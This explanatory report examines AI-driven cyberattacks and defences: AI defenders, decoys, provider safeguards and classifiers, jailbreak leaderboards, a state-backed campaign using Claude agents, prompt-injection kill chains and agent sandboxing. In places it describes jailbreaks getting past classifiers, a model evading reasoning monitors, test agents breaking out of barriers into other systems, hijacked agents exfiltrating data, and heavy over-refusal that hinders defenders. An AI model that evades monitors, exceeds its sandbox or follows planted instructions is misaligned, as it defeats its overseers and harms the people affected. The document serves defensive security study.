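Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, put an AI defender into the same networks as an AI attacker. The defender could tighten settings, watch for intrusions and respond while the attacker was working. Depending on the scenario, the attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its goals without a defender and 0% to 55% with one. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of machines it compromised fell from 16 to none. In a company scenario, the attacker progressed a third as fast and compromised 45% fewer machines.

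A smaller model did much worse as the defender in that company scenario. It detected the attacker ten times sooner than the stronger model and removed malware that the stronger model had left alone, but it never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A short T(detect) does not help if the response leaves the intruder with working credentials.

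These results probably overstate what a company could achieve with an AI defender. In one arrangement, the defender had full control of every machine, which few companies would grant to an AI agent. The network was also simulated, so the defender's actions could not inconvenience real customers. The tests don't separate catching an attacker from closing weaknesses before the attacker reaches them. Most of the authors work for companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

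### Endpoint detection against automated attackers

Endpoint detection can block hostile programs as well as raise alarms, but it has done poorly at blocking those prepared by AI. In *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), six endpoint products stopped unmodified attack tools in 15 of 18 tests but failed to block programs prepared by AI agents in 71 of 90 runs. The agents ran on small, cheap models. The researchers did not count alarms, so some products may have detected programs they did not block.

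Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, show the effect of responding to alarms automatically. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool for testing networks, and they ran it against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender. In early trials, Defender's automatic response isolated machines, restricted user accounts and stopped attempts to steal passwords or move between machines. Several runs in a row produced almost no results, which got in the way of the researchers' plan to compare Defender's settings.

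Defender had an advantage in those trials that it would lack against a new intruder, because alerts from earlier runs had already raised the machines' risk scores when the next attack began. The researchers had to clear the old alerts after each experiment. The trials are good evidence that automatic containment can beat an automated attacker once it triggers, but weak evidence about how soon it would trigger on a network with no earlier alerts. Prinos and Brush also cite a study of eleven commercial endpoint products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

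### Slowing the intruder down

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. At Harbeck, the tracking website might be allowed to query the database about shipments but connect to nothing else inside the company. If an intruder on the web server tries to reach the file server, the firewall blocks and records the attempt, which lengthens T(intruder) and can shorten T(detect). The attackers at the internet provider were able to place files on three neighbouring servers and pass traffic through an internal relay, which suggests that the servers could connect to each other fairly freely.

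Some access limits can block a harmful request without anyone first detecting an intruder. Eurasia Review gives the example of a software vendor hired to organise one customer's engineering drawings. Its account legitimately reads thousands of files overnight and then requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. An alarm based on volume is useless here. A file service that restricts the account to the vendor's assignment can refuse the last request without working out whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its password or was running an AI agent.

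However, someone has to specify what each account may see, and some accounts need to see everything. A provider's billing software, for example, has to read subscriber records. Limiting how many records an account can request at once can partly solve this. Harbeck's website looks up one shipment at a time, so the database can refuse any request from the site for 50,000 customers' records. An agent could still collect the records one by one, but that would take much longer and look strange.

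### Decoys on the attacker's path

Decoy servers and credentials are attractive against fast agents because they can cut T(detect) to seconds and defenders can use them without knowing the attacker's tools. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested how well decoys work on small AI models attacking a simulated record service.

In exploratory runs, the service leaked a real key on a developer page, and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent ignored every decoy, because an attacker that has already found a way in has no reason to explore. It took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

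Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, with 20 runs each. With the leak in place, the agent stole the records every time. With the leak removed, it never succeeded. In the last version, the page served a decoy key. The agent again never succeeded, and in 19 of 20 runs it used the decoy and the system cut it off. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the decoy added detection. Detection matters if the attacker has other routes, since an agent that is only blocked on one will look for another. The models were far weaker than the best ones now available, and with only 20 runs per version, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%.

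In another test, Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid key and had it log in to a decoy server. The system refused the attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds after the login began, while a legitimate program on the same network completed all 100 of its requests. A response that fast would leave plenty of time within the seven minutes at the internet provider, provided the intruder reaches the decoy before the real data.

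Legitimate AI agents weaken the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an authorised agent that had been given the correct key instead used a decoy key it found on the developers' page, and lost its access. The ban lasted only 15 minutes and applied only to that agent, which seems right for a response to a signal that can be wrong.

Decoys can also help identify which AI model an attacker is using. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that demand something revealing, such as a written explanation for a change, before handing over fake credentials. They identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time, using the agent's wording and any model name it volunteered. When they told agents to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but writing style still gave useful clues. Identifying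 the model could help investigators link intrusions to each other, but it doesn't stop an intrusion in progress.

Attack agents can learn to spot decoys too. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that recognised 97% of common open-source decoy servers when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Decoys that copy a company's real systems should be harder to recognise. An agent that avoids everything suspicious may also skip some genuine targets, which helps the defender a little.

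### What a false alarm costs

Large organisations cannot have people read every alert. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security centres that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, belonged to real attacks. At one minute per alert, reading even 24,000 would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts.

AI triage addresses this by having a language model collect the logs around each alert, check whether the same account or machine has triggered others, and rank the result for an analyst. At the internet provider, it might have connected a burst of database queries, a new file on a neighbouring server and a blocked connection, which could each seem harmless alone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that AI companies develop and test such tools with defenders.

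Triage makes the number of alerts manageable, but it doesn't by itself make automatic shutdowns safe. If a model recognises 99% of real alerts and wrongly passes on 1% of false ones, then out of 24,000 alerts a day it passes on about 240 false alerts and two real ones. An analyst can work through 242 alerts in a day, but can't get to each one within five minutes. Automatically shutting down every flagged account would lock out about 120 innocent users for each intruder.

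Whether an alert justifies a shutdown depends on what the shutdown interrupts. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss if a real attack continues, and C the cost of a needless shutdown. Acting is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, so p must exceed C / (C + L). Suppose a theft would cost Harbeck £100,000. Isolating the invoicing clerk's laptop for an hour costs perhaps £200 in lost work, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%. Taking the customer database offline stops deliveries and costs £20,000, so the chance must be above about 17%. An alert with a 1% chance of being real therefore justifies isolating the laptop but not taking the database offline. Someone using a decoy key on the database server might justify doing both.

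Attackers can also exploit automatic shutdowns. If failed logins disable an account, an intruder can lock out a whole department by deliberately entering wrong passwords, perhaps while stealing data elsewhere. Blocking one source address or ending one session is harder to abuse than disabling the account.

Microsoft recommends running each new Defender rule for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so that a company can add exceptions for its own software before the rule takes effect. This avoids many false alarms, but the delay matters because an attacker can switch frameworks within weeks. A mistaken restriction can also take longer to lift than to impose. In Prinos and Brush's tests, their software could release isolated machines automatically, but someone had to release restricted user accounts by hand.

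## What can safeguards in the attacker's AI model stop?

Mail filters, login checks and network alarms start working when an attacker first contacts the victim. By then the attacker may have spent days preparing with an AI model, and only the company that runs the model can see that work. That company can keep most attackers from using its strongest model for the most dangerous tasks, and can sometimes uncover a whole campaign at once, but it can't stop an attacker who uses someone else's model.

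### From the request to the ban

Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a program that encrypts Harbeck's file server. The model runs on its developer's computers, so the request has to get past the developer's safeguards.

One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model still judges requests mostly from the conversation, however, and users can lie or keep rephrasing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need on average about 12 attempts with Astra and two or three with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a wording that works can use it again. But a dozen refused requests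 for ransomware also give the company a good reason to look at the account.

Classifiers check both requests and replies during the conversation, so a user who gets the model to comply still has to get past them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine activity inside the model as well as the text.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that text. The reasoning may show what a piece of code is for even when the code itself looks harmless. OpenAI uses this monitoring mainly to stop its models from taking unauthorised actions of their own. The monitoring may become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

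Account monitoring looks at many conversations together, often after they have ended. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or ban users it suspects of breaking its rules. Monitoring requires records, so by default Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers. A banned attacker can try to open another account, so bans work best where accounts are hard to get.

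### One model with two levels of safeguards

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A blocked user therefore often still gets help, but from a weaker model that has its own safeguards.

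Anthropic published the categories its classifiers use in July, for the earlier Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from endpoint detection, sending stolen data out | Aims to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines | Aims to block everything |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allows many requests but blocks a large share |
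| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, setting up firewalls | Aims to allow everything |

The second row is the hardest to handle. Penetration testers are paid to break into their clients' networks, and they ask a model for the same things a criminal would. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't tell that from the text.

These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related kinds of misuse. A persuasive email to Harbeck's invoicing clerk would be very hard to catch anyway, because it looks much like honest business mail.

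Anthropic also has the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually gains only a harmless answer. The drawback is that the classifiers also block some legitimate users' requests.

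In a test before Fable 5's release, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, which is probably the more informative result. Anthropic doesn't expect to rule out universal jailbreaks. It wants to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect the search before anyone uses one at scale.

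### Who gets the looser version

Vetting can establish who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply with a government identity document. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

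OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which offers approved defenders the company's general models through Daybreak Blue and models trained specifically for security work through Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of these, went first to a select group of Red customers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

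Attackers have reason to steal vetted accounts, so the companies impose conventional security controls on their customers. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved networks, so a stolen key does not work elsewhere. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and rule out long-lived keys. These rules protect only the restricted models, and most stolen keys are for ordinary ones.

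### Thirty intrusions seen from one place

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work in its September 2025 attacks. Its roughly 30 targets were in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

Anthropic published its own account that November. The human operators chose the targets and built a framework that gave tasks to many copies of Claude. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. At the busiest point they made thousands of requests, often several per second. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, for example to approve moving from scanning a network to attacking it, or to decide which data to take.

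The safeguards that act during a conversation didn't stop the group, which had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

Ten days is slow when an intruder can reach an internet provider's subscriber records in seven minutes, so the bans came too late for the organisations already breached. But each victim could see at most the intrusion into its own systems, and only if its alarms worked. Anthropic could see the instructions, the other targets and the stolen material as the agents sorted it, and it could interrupt attacks on organisations that did not know they were targets.

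Claude also sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secrets it had discovered, so the operators had to check its results. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this obstacle to fade. They point to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers spent a year dealing with reports of invented flaws, but now receive more reports of confirmed flaws than they did before AI.

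Security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for leaving out technical details, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations could have searched for in their own logs. Those addresses would have been much more useful to them than a warning that 30 organisations were attacked.

### Splitting the work and stealing access

GTG-1002 was visible partly because it relied heavily on one company's model. In February 2026 researchers discovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's GPT models and Claude. In such a case, OpenAI might see someone sorting a list of servers while Anthropic sees someone debugging a script, and neither request would justify a ban by itself.

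Each company can only connect activity on its own service, so keeping longer records doesn't solve this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers, cloud platforms and governments would share signs of misuse. Providers could start by comparing the addresses and account details of users they ban. They would have to do this quickly, because an attacker can change accounts in minutes, and without sharing innocent customers' conversations.

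Other attackers use access that someone else pays for, as the ARTEX agents did when they pooled stolen keys in October 2026. To the provider, they look like a paying customer with a normal history and possibly special permissions. The provider can notice when a shipping company suddenly starts asking about password databases at night, but banning the account also cuts off the victim, whereas replacing the key stops only the thief. If Harbeck's own key for an AI service leaked, a spending limit and a restriction to its own network addresses would do more than the model's refusals could.

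### Choosing a different model

An attacker can also pick a provider with weaker safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured how much safeguards differ between providers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques on four companies' main models, asking for help with cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of the five areas.

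| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

These totals include weapons as well as cyberattacks, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The researchers also left out methods that adapt to a model's answers, which a serious attacker would use. A result of zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which could mean 300,000 working combinations out of more than 100 million. But the gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance, and Timm and colleagues think the companies with weaker safeguards could close much of it with published methods that their competitors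 already use.

An attacker who can break Grok's safeguards for $58 has little reason to spend months breaking Fable's. How much the attacker gains by using Grok instead depends on how much less capable it is than Fable.

In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who relied mainly on Chinese AI models. He had left a file server open to the internet, which exposed his scripts, target lists and complete records of his AI agent at work. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he ran DeepSeek in an open-source agent framework and also tested four other Chinese models. He barely used Western tools. He had ten interactions with Claude Code in three sessions, mostly to check the connection, and hid them behind a proxy, but he connected to DeepSeek directly.

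DeepSeek's agent worked through its targets without help. It found a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded a published exploit and located 84 running copies, but every one required a login setting or an identifier it didn't have. It rated Langflow too rare to justify more effort and moved on to n8n, a much more popular automation tool. It sampled about 100 of more than 25,000 Chinese installations, checked the versions of around 40 and found three vulnerable ones. Its attacks on those three also failed. Unit 42 says this compressed hundreds of hours of human analysis into minutes, an estimate that seems high for checking about 100 addresses.

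The agent never broke in anywhere on its own. Working by hand, the man running it stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment and gained control of 11 servers running Marimo, a programming tool. So no model-level safeguard appears to have stopped any of these attacks, and the targets' login settings did more to block them.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run them on their own computers. But this attacker used the company's hosted service, where DeepSeek could in principle have monitored or banned him. So the case is better evidence that providers differ than that open models can't be policed. He may also have chosen DeepSeek for its price, or because Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, so it isn't clear how much Claude's safeguards deterred him.

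### Can a downloadable model keep its safeguards?

An attacker who uses an open-weight model controls the whole system. They can switch off any classifier that comes with the model, nobody keeps records of their requests, and there is no account to ban. The model still has its refusal training, but Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a little further training on new examples can remove it.

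A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training data to remove texts that could help someone make biological weapons, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as with earlier methods. Filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

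This shows that a safeguard can survive in a model its developer no longer controls, at least in small models and for a while. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks. Texts about dangerous pathogens are fairly separate from other writing, whereas knowledge of how to attack a program overlaps with knowledge of how to write one. To repair a path traversal flaw, for example, a model has to understand what the flaw lets an attacker do. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attacks arise more from general reasoning about code than from memorised exploits, and that agents can look up whatever they lack while they work. Filtering might do better on narrow specialisms, such as the protocols that control power stations, but that would need testing.

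Developers of closed models also have to stop others from copying their models' abilities. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can reproduce a model's skills without its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's newest protections cut the amount of data collected for distillation by 90 to 99%. That slows the spread of abilities to models without safeguards, but open-weight developers also improve their models in other ways.

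### What the safeguards cost defenders

The argument against heavy safeguards is that they hinder defenders every day while determined attackers switch to other tools. Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the model still has the underlying abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models.

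Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5 don't show how heavy this burden is, because they average over all users. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but if one session in fifty were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall figure would be only 2%. The burden can shrink, though. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it is just as hard to misuse. If so, many of the earlier blocks gave no protection.

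Vetted access helps defenders who can get it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A small testing firm without any of the accepted accreditations must provide a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable, but they don't apply to a criminal using an open model.

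The most disruptive episode came in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if its tests are right, the shutdown deprived defenders of a strong tool for almost three weeks while barely hindering attackers. Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique, but this also interrupts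 more of users' ordinary programming work.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily he can use it and how easily he can learn of it. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner finds that flaw. By the same logic, a safeguard denies an attacker only the advantage the protected model has over the best other model he can use, and that advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a better open model.

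Supporters of safeguards can accept this and still think them worthwhile. The difference is largest just after a new model appears, which is also when software makers most need time to use it to find and fix flaws. Attackers who stay with a closed model leave evidence, such as the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Those who switch must use a weaker model or set up their own, which takes money and skill that many criminals lack.

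Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers don't need the best model. An agent that fails on 99 targets out of 100 can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing, so denying criminals the best model may not change their business much. They want defenders to build strong offensive AI and use it to learn where attacks will come. But they would confine those agents to audited test networks and release only defensive versions, which is a form of restricted access. The disagreement is mostly about how much protection to expect from restrictions and how much inconvenience to accept in return.

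Supporters of these safeguards are probably right about unskilled criminals and the first months after a model's release, while critics are probably right about well-funded groups and mass attacks on poorly defended targets. Nobody has published figures on how many blocked attackers gave up and how many switched models. Providers can't produce these figures alone because they lose sight of attackers who leave.

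## What do ordinary controls catch when an AI agent is hijacked or oversteps?

Ordinary controls rarely detect when someone hijacks an AI agent, but they can block or reveal much of what the agent does next. Harbeck can't restrict a criminal's model, but its invoicing agent runs on the company's own systems, so Harbeck decides which files the agent can open and where it can send data. The same limits apply when an agent oversteps with no attacker involved. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems, at OpenAI by finding a way around the barriers and at Anthropic because someone had left a barrier out.

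### From planted text to stolen data

Prompt injection is only the start of an attack on an agent. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, call planted text that behaves like hostile software "promptware", and they divide a full attack into seven stages. A kill chain is a sequence of steps that an attacker works through, so a defender who blocks one step can stop whatever depends on it. Applied to Harbeck's invoicing agent, the stages look like this:

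| Stage | What happens at Harbeck | Conventional control that can act | What it would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent reads a supplier's email containing hidden instructions | Mail filter, limits on whose mail the agent reads | Usually nothing wrong, since the supplier is real |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to ignore its rules | None directly | Nothing, because no account gains any rights |
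| Reconnaissance | The model lists the files and tools it can reach | Least privilege, decoy files, logs | Requests for folders that invoicing never uses |
| Persistence | The instructions enter the agent's memory or stay in the mailbox | Write restrictions on memory, regular resets | A memory entry created just after an outside email |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from a web page | Outbound traffic control | Repeated requests to an address the job doesn't need |
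| Lateral movement | The agent passes the instructions to other agents or uses another application | Separate identities, segmentation, sending limits | Near-identical messages to many recipients, or a login to an unfamiliar system |
| Actions on objective | The agent sends out the customer list, changes bank details or runs a program | Access checks, sandboxing, outbound traffic control, human approval | A bulk read, a new payee or an unexpected command line |

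Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking the model. Account-level controls can't detect a jailbreak, but they still limit its effects, because a jailbroken model can't open a database its account has no access to.

Attackers can skip stages. They don't need a jailbreak if the hidden text asks for something the agent does routinely, such as sending a document to a supplier. Memory and remote control are also optional. But every attack has to end in a harmful action, so a company with little time should probably start with the controls in the last row.

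Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their count, 22 reached at least four stages of an attack, nine of those reached five, and none went further. No attack from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 since. Most of these were demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish longer and more impressive chains, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

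The findings on remote control are encouraging for conventional defences. Only two of the 36 attacks controlled the agent entirely through text. In one of them, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from GitHub pages. Several others got the agent to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control software, which endpoint detection and network monitoring are designed to find. Hijacking an agent with command-line access can therefore lead to a fairly ordinary intrusion, while an agent that only reads and sends email leaves fewer traces.

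Mail agents can also spread an attack by themselves. In 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm called Morris II, an email whose hidden text made an AI mail assistant copy that text into its outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. A defender can catch this by comparing incoming and outgoing messages. An ordinary hourly cap on how many new recipients the agent can write to would slow the spread, whatever the text contained.

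### Limits around the agent

A sandbox is a confined space in which a program runs. The operating system or a surrounding virtual machine blocks any attempt to open files, start programs or make connections outside it. The invoicing agent might get one folder for attachments and a connection to the invoice system, but no command line. If planted text tells it to run a downloaded program, the request fails, even if the text has completely fooled the model. Brodt and colleagues class sandboxing as one of the few measures that prevent harm outright, but say it restricts the agent heavily.

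An agent with a separate identity has its own account instead of using the clerk's. If it logs in as the clerk, the access checks let it see everything the clerk can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them opened a file. If the agent has its own account, Harbeck can give it narrower rights, raise an alarm when it does something that only people do, and cut it off without locking out the clerk.

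Short-lived credentials do little during a hijacking because the agent already holds a valid token. Limiting each token to one task protects better. For example, a token for answering one supplier might give access only to that supplier's invoices, so a hidden request for the whole customer list would fail.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should by default be unable to contact anything. For each task, it would receive a permission naming the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. A small program beside the agent would intercept every request and allow it, deny it or remove the sensitive parts, following rules stored where the agent can't change them. Tran and colleagues point out that fixed rules like these can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from sending too much information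 to an approved one. This gap lets the attack through a real supplier's mailbox get past Harbeck's controls.

Lists of approved addresses also have gaps. In 2025 researchers showed that Salesforce's AI agent would send customer data to an address on its trusted list whose registration had expired, which anyone could buy for $5. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran one harmless-looking network command without asking. Looking up an address contacts an outside server, so an attacker could smuggle data out in the name being looked up. Someone has to review the list regularly, and the rules have to cover every way of contacting an outside server.

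Logs should record each tool the agent calls, the account it uses, the data it touches and where that data goes. Harbeck would also need to record which message the agent had read just before. Otherwise an investigator would see an export of customer records but not the email that caused it. The agent must not be able to edit these logs.

Human approval works best for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying money, deleting records or sending confidential data outside. Suppose the agent handles 200 messages a day and takes five actions on each. A clerk who spent ten seconds approving each action would need nearly three hours a day, and she would soon approve everything unread. If only payments to new accounts and bulk disclosures needed approval, she might see ten requests a day and could check them properly. The approval screen should display the real recipient and amount, taken from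 the payment system, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe the payment.

None of these limits helps much when the harm is a bad judgement. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant looks up, and it downgrades a serious alert, so no analyst looks at the attack. The accounts and servers remain intact, and the assistant has used only its normal rights.

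### The model as an untrusted part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a secure design should assume nothing about how the model behaves, including whether it will ignore planted text. An operating system treats every program this way. A small trusted component, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before the system acts on it, so the system doesn't need to know whether the program is trustworthy.

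They give two reasons for not leaving such decisions to the model. Natural language is ambiguous, so a model can misread what its user has authorised. Attackers have also repeatedly found ways past trained defences, first in image recognition and now in language models. Rules can also be tightened without allowing anything new, which retraining a model does not guarantee. If Harbeck removes one permission from the agent's list, everything the old list prohibited is still prohibited.

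Fernandes and colleagues examined eleven attacks on real agents to see which established security principles each violated. All eleven involved sensitive data flowing somewhere it shouldn't, and at least six involved excessive rights. In one, a planted instruction entered the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image. Either a rule preventing outside documents from writing to memory or a rule against contacting arbitrary servers would have stopped this.

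This retrospective analysis identifies a rule that would have blocked each attack, but it doesn't show that anyone could have written all those rules in advance and still had a useful product.

The main objection to tight limits is that they make the agent useless. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job can change with every sentence its user types. If Harbeck's clerk writes "sort out the dispute with this supplier", the agent may need last year's invoices, the tracking system and the supplier's website. A strict policy would stop it from finishing the task, while a generous one would give a hijacker broad access. A second model could write a policy for each task, but attackers might manipulate that model.

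Fernandes and colleagues accept much of this, and treat translating a user's request into reliable formal rules as an open research problem. Following data through a model is also hard. Suppose a system labels each document as confidential or public and tracks where the contents go. When a model reads several documents together, nobody can tell which of them influenced its answer, so the answer has to carry all their labels. After a few steps everything counts as confidential and the agent can't send anything. Designers can permit exceptions, such as letting a person release a particular document, but each exception is a decision somebody can get wrong.

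The survey by Brodt and colleagues points the same way, since every measure they class as full prevention significantly reduces usability.

The objection seems strong for general-purpose assistants and weak for agents with narrow jobs. An invoicing agent does perhaps a dozen things, and Harbeck could list the permissions it needs in an afternoon. Coding agents are harder to restrict because their work requires running commands, installing software and often reading the web. They were the target in seven of the 21 most recent attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected.

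### A poisoned package, caught in 31 minutes

Attackers can also reach agents through the software used to build them, and conventional scanning has a good record against this. Developers usually install some packages, ready-made pieces of code, from public libraries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). The two credential-stealing versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, appeared there on 17 November 2026. They needed no prompt injection because the malicious code ran whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed, even if nobody used the framework. The framework itself kept working normally.

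PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded a second, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Help Net Security reports that in this version the attacker had restored one of Microsoft's original files and moved the startup code elsewhere, so the change was harder to spot. Several security companies, including StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the malicious versions and published analyses.

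These scanners compare a new release with the previous one and look for suspicious additions, such as code that runs automatically at startup, reads password files or contacts an unfamiliar address. They don't need to be designed for AI agents, because hostile code in an agent framework looks like hostile code in any other package.

TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on the package's average of 6,900 a day. That figure matches only the first 31 minutes, and the same rate over all 39 minutes gives about 187. Both numbers are rough, since some downloads would have come from scanners and copying services, and developers whose settings specified an older version would not have received the new one. Nobody has established how many people lost secrets.

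The response was fast by recent standards. A similar attack on LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, lasted a few hours in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). But even half an hour is long enough for hostile code to run. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that a Claude model published to PyPI during a security test. Within an hour, 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner.

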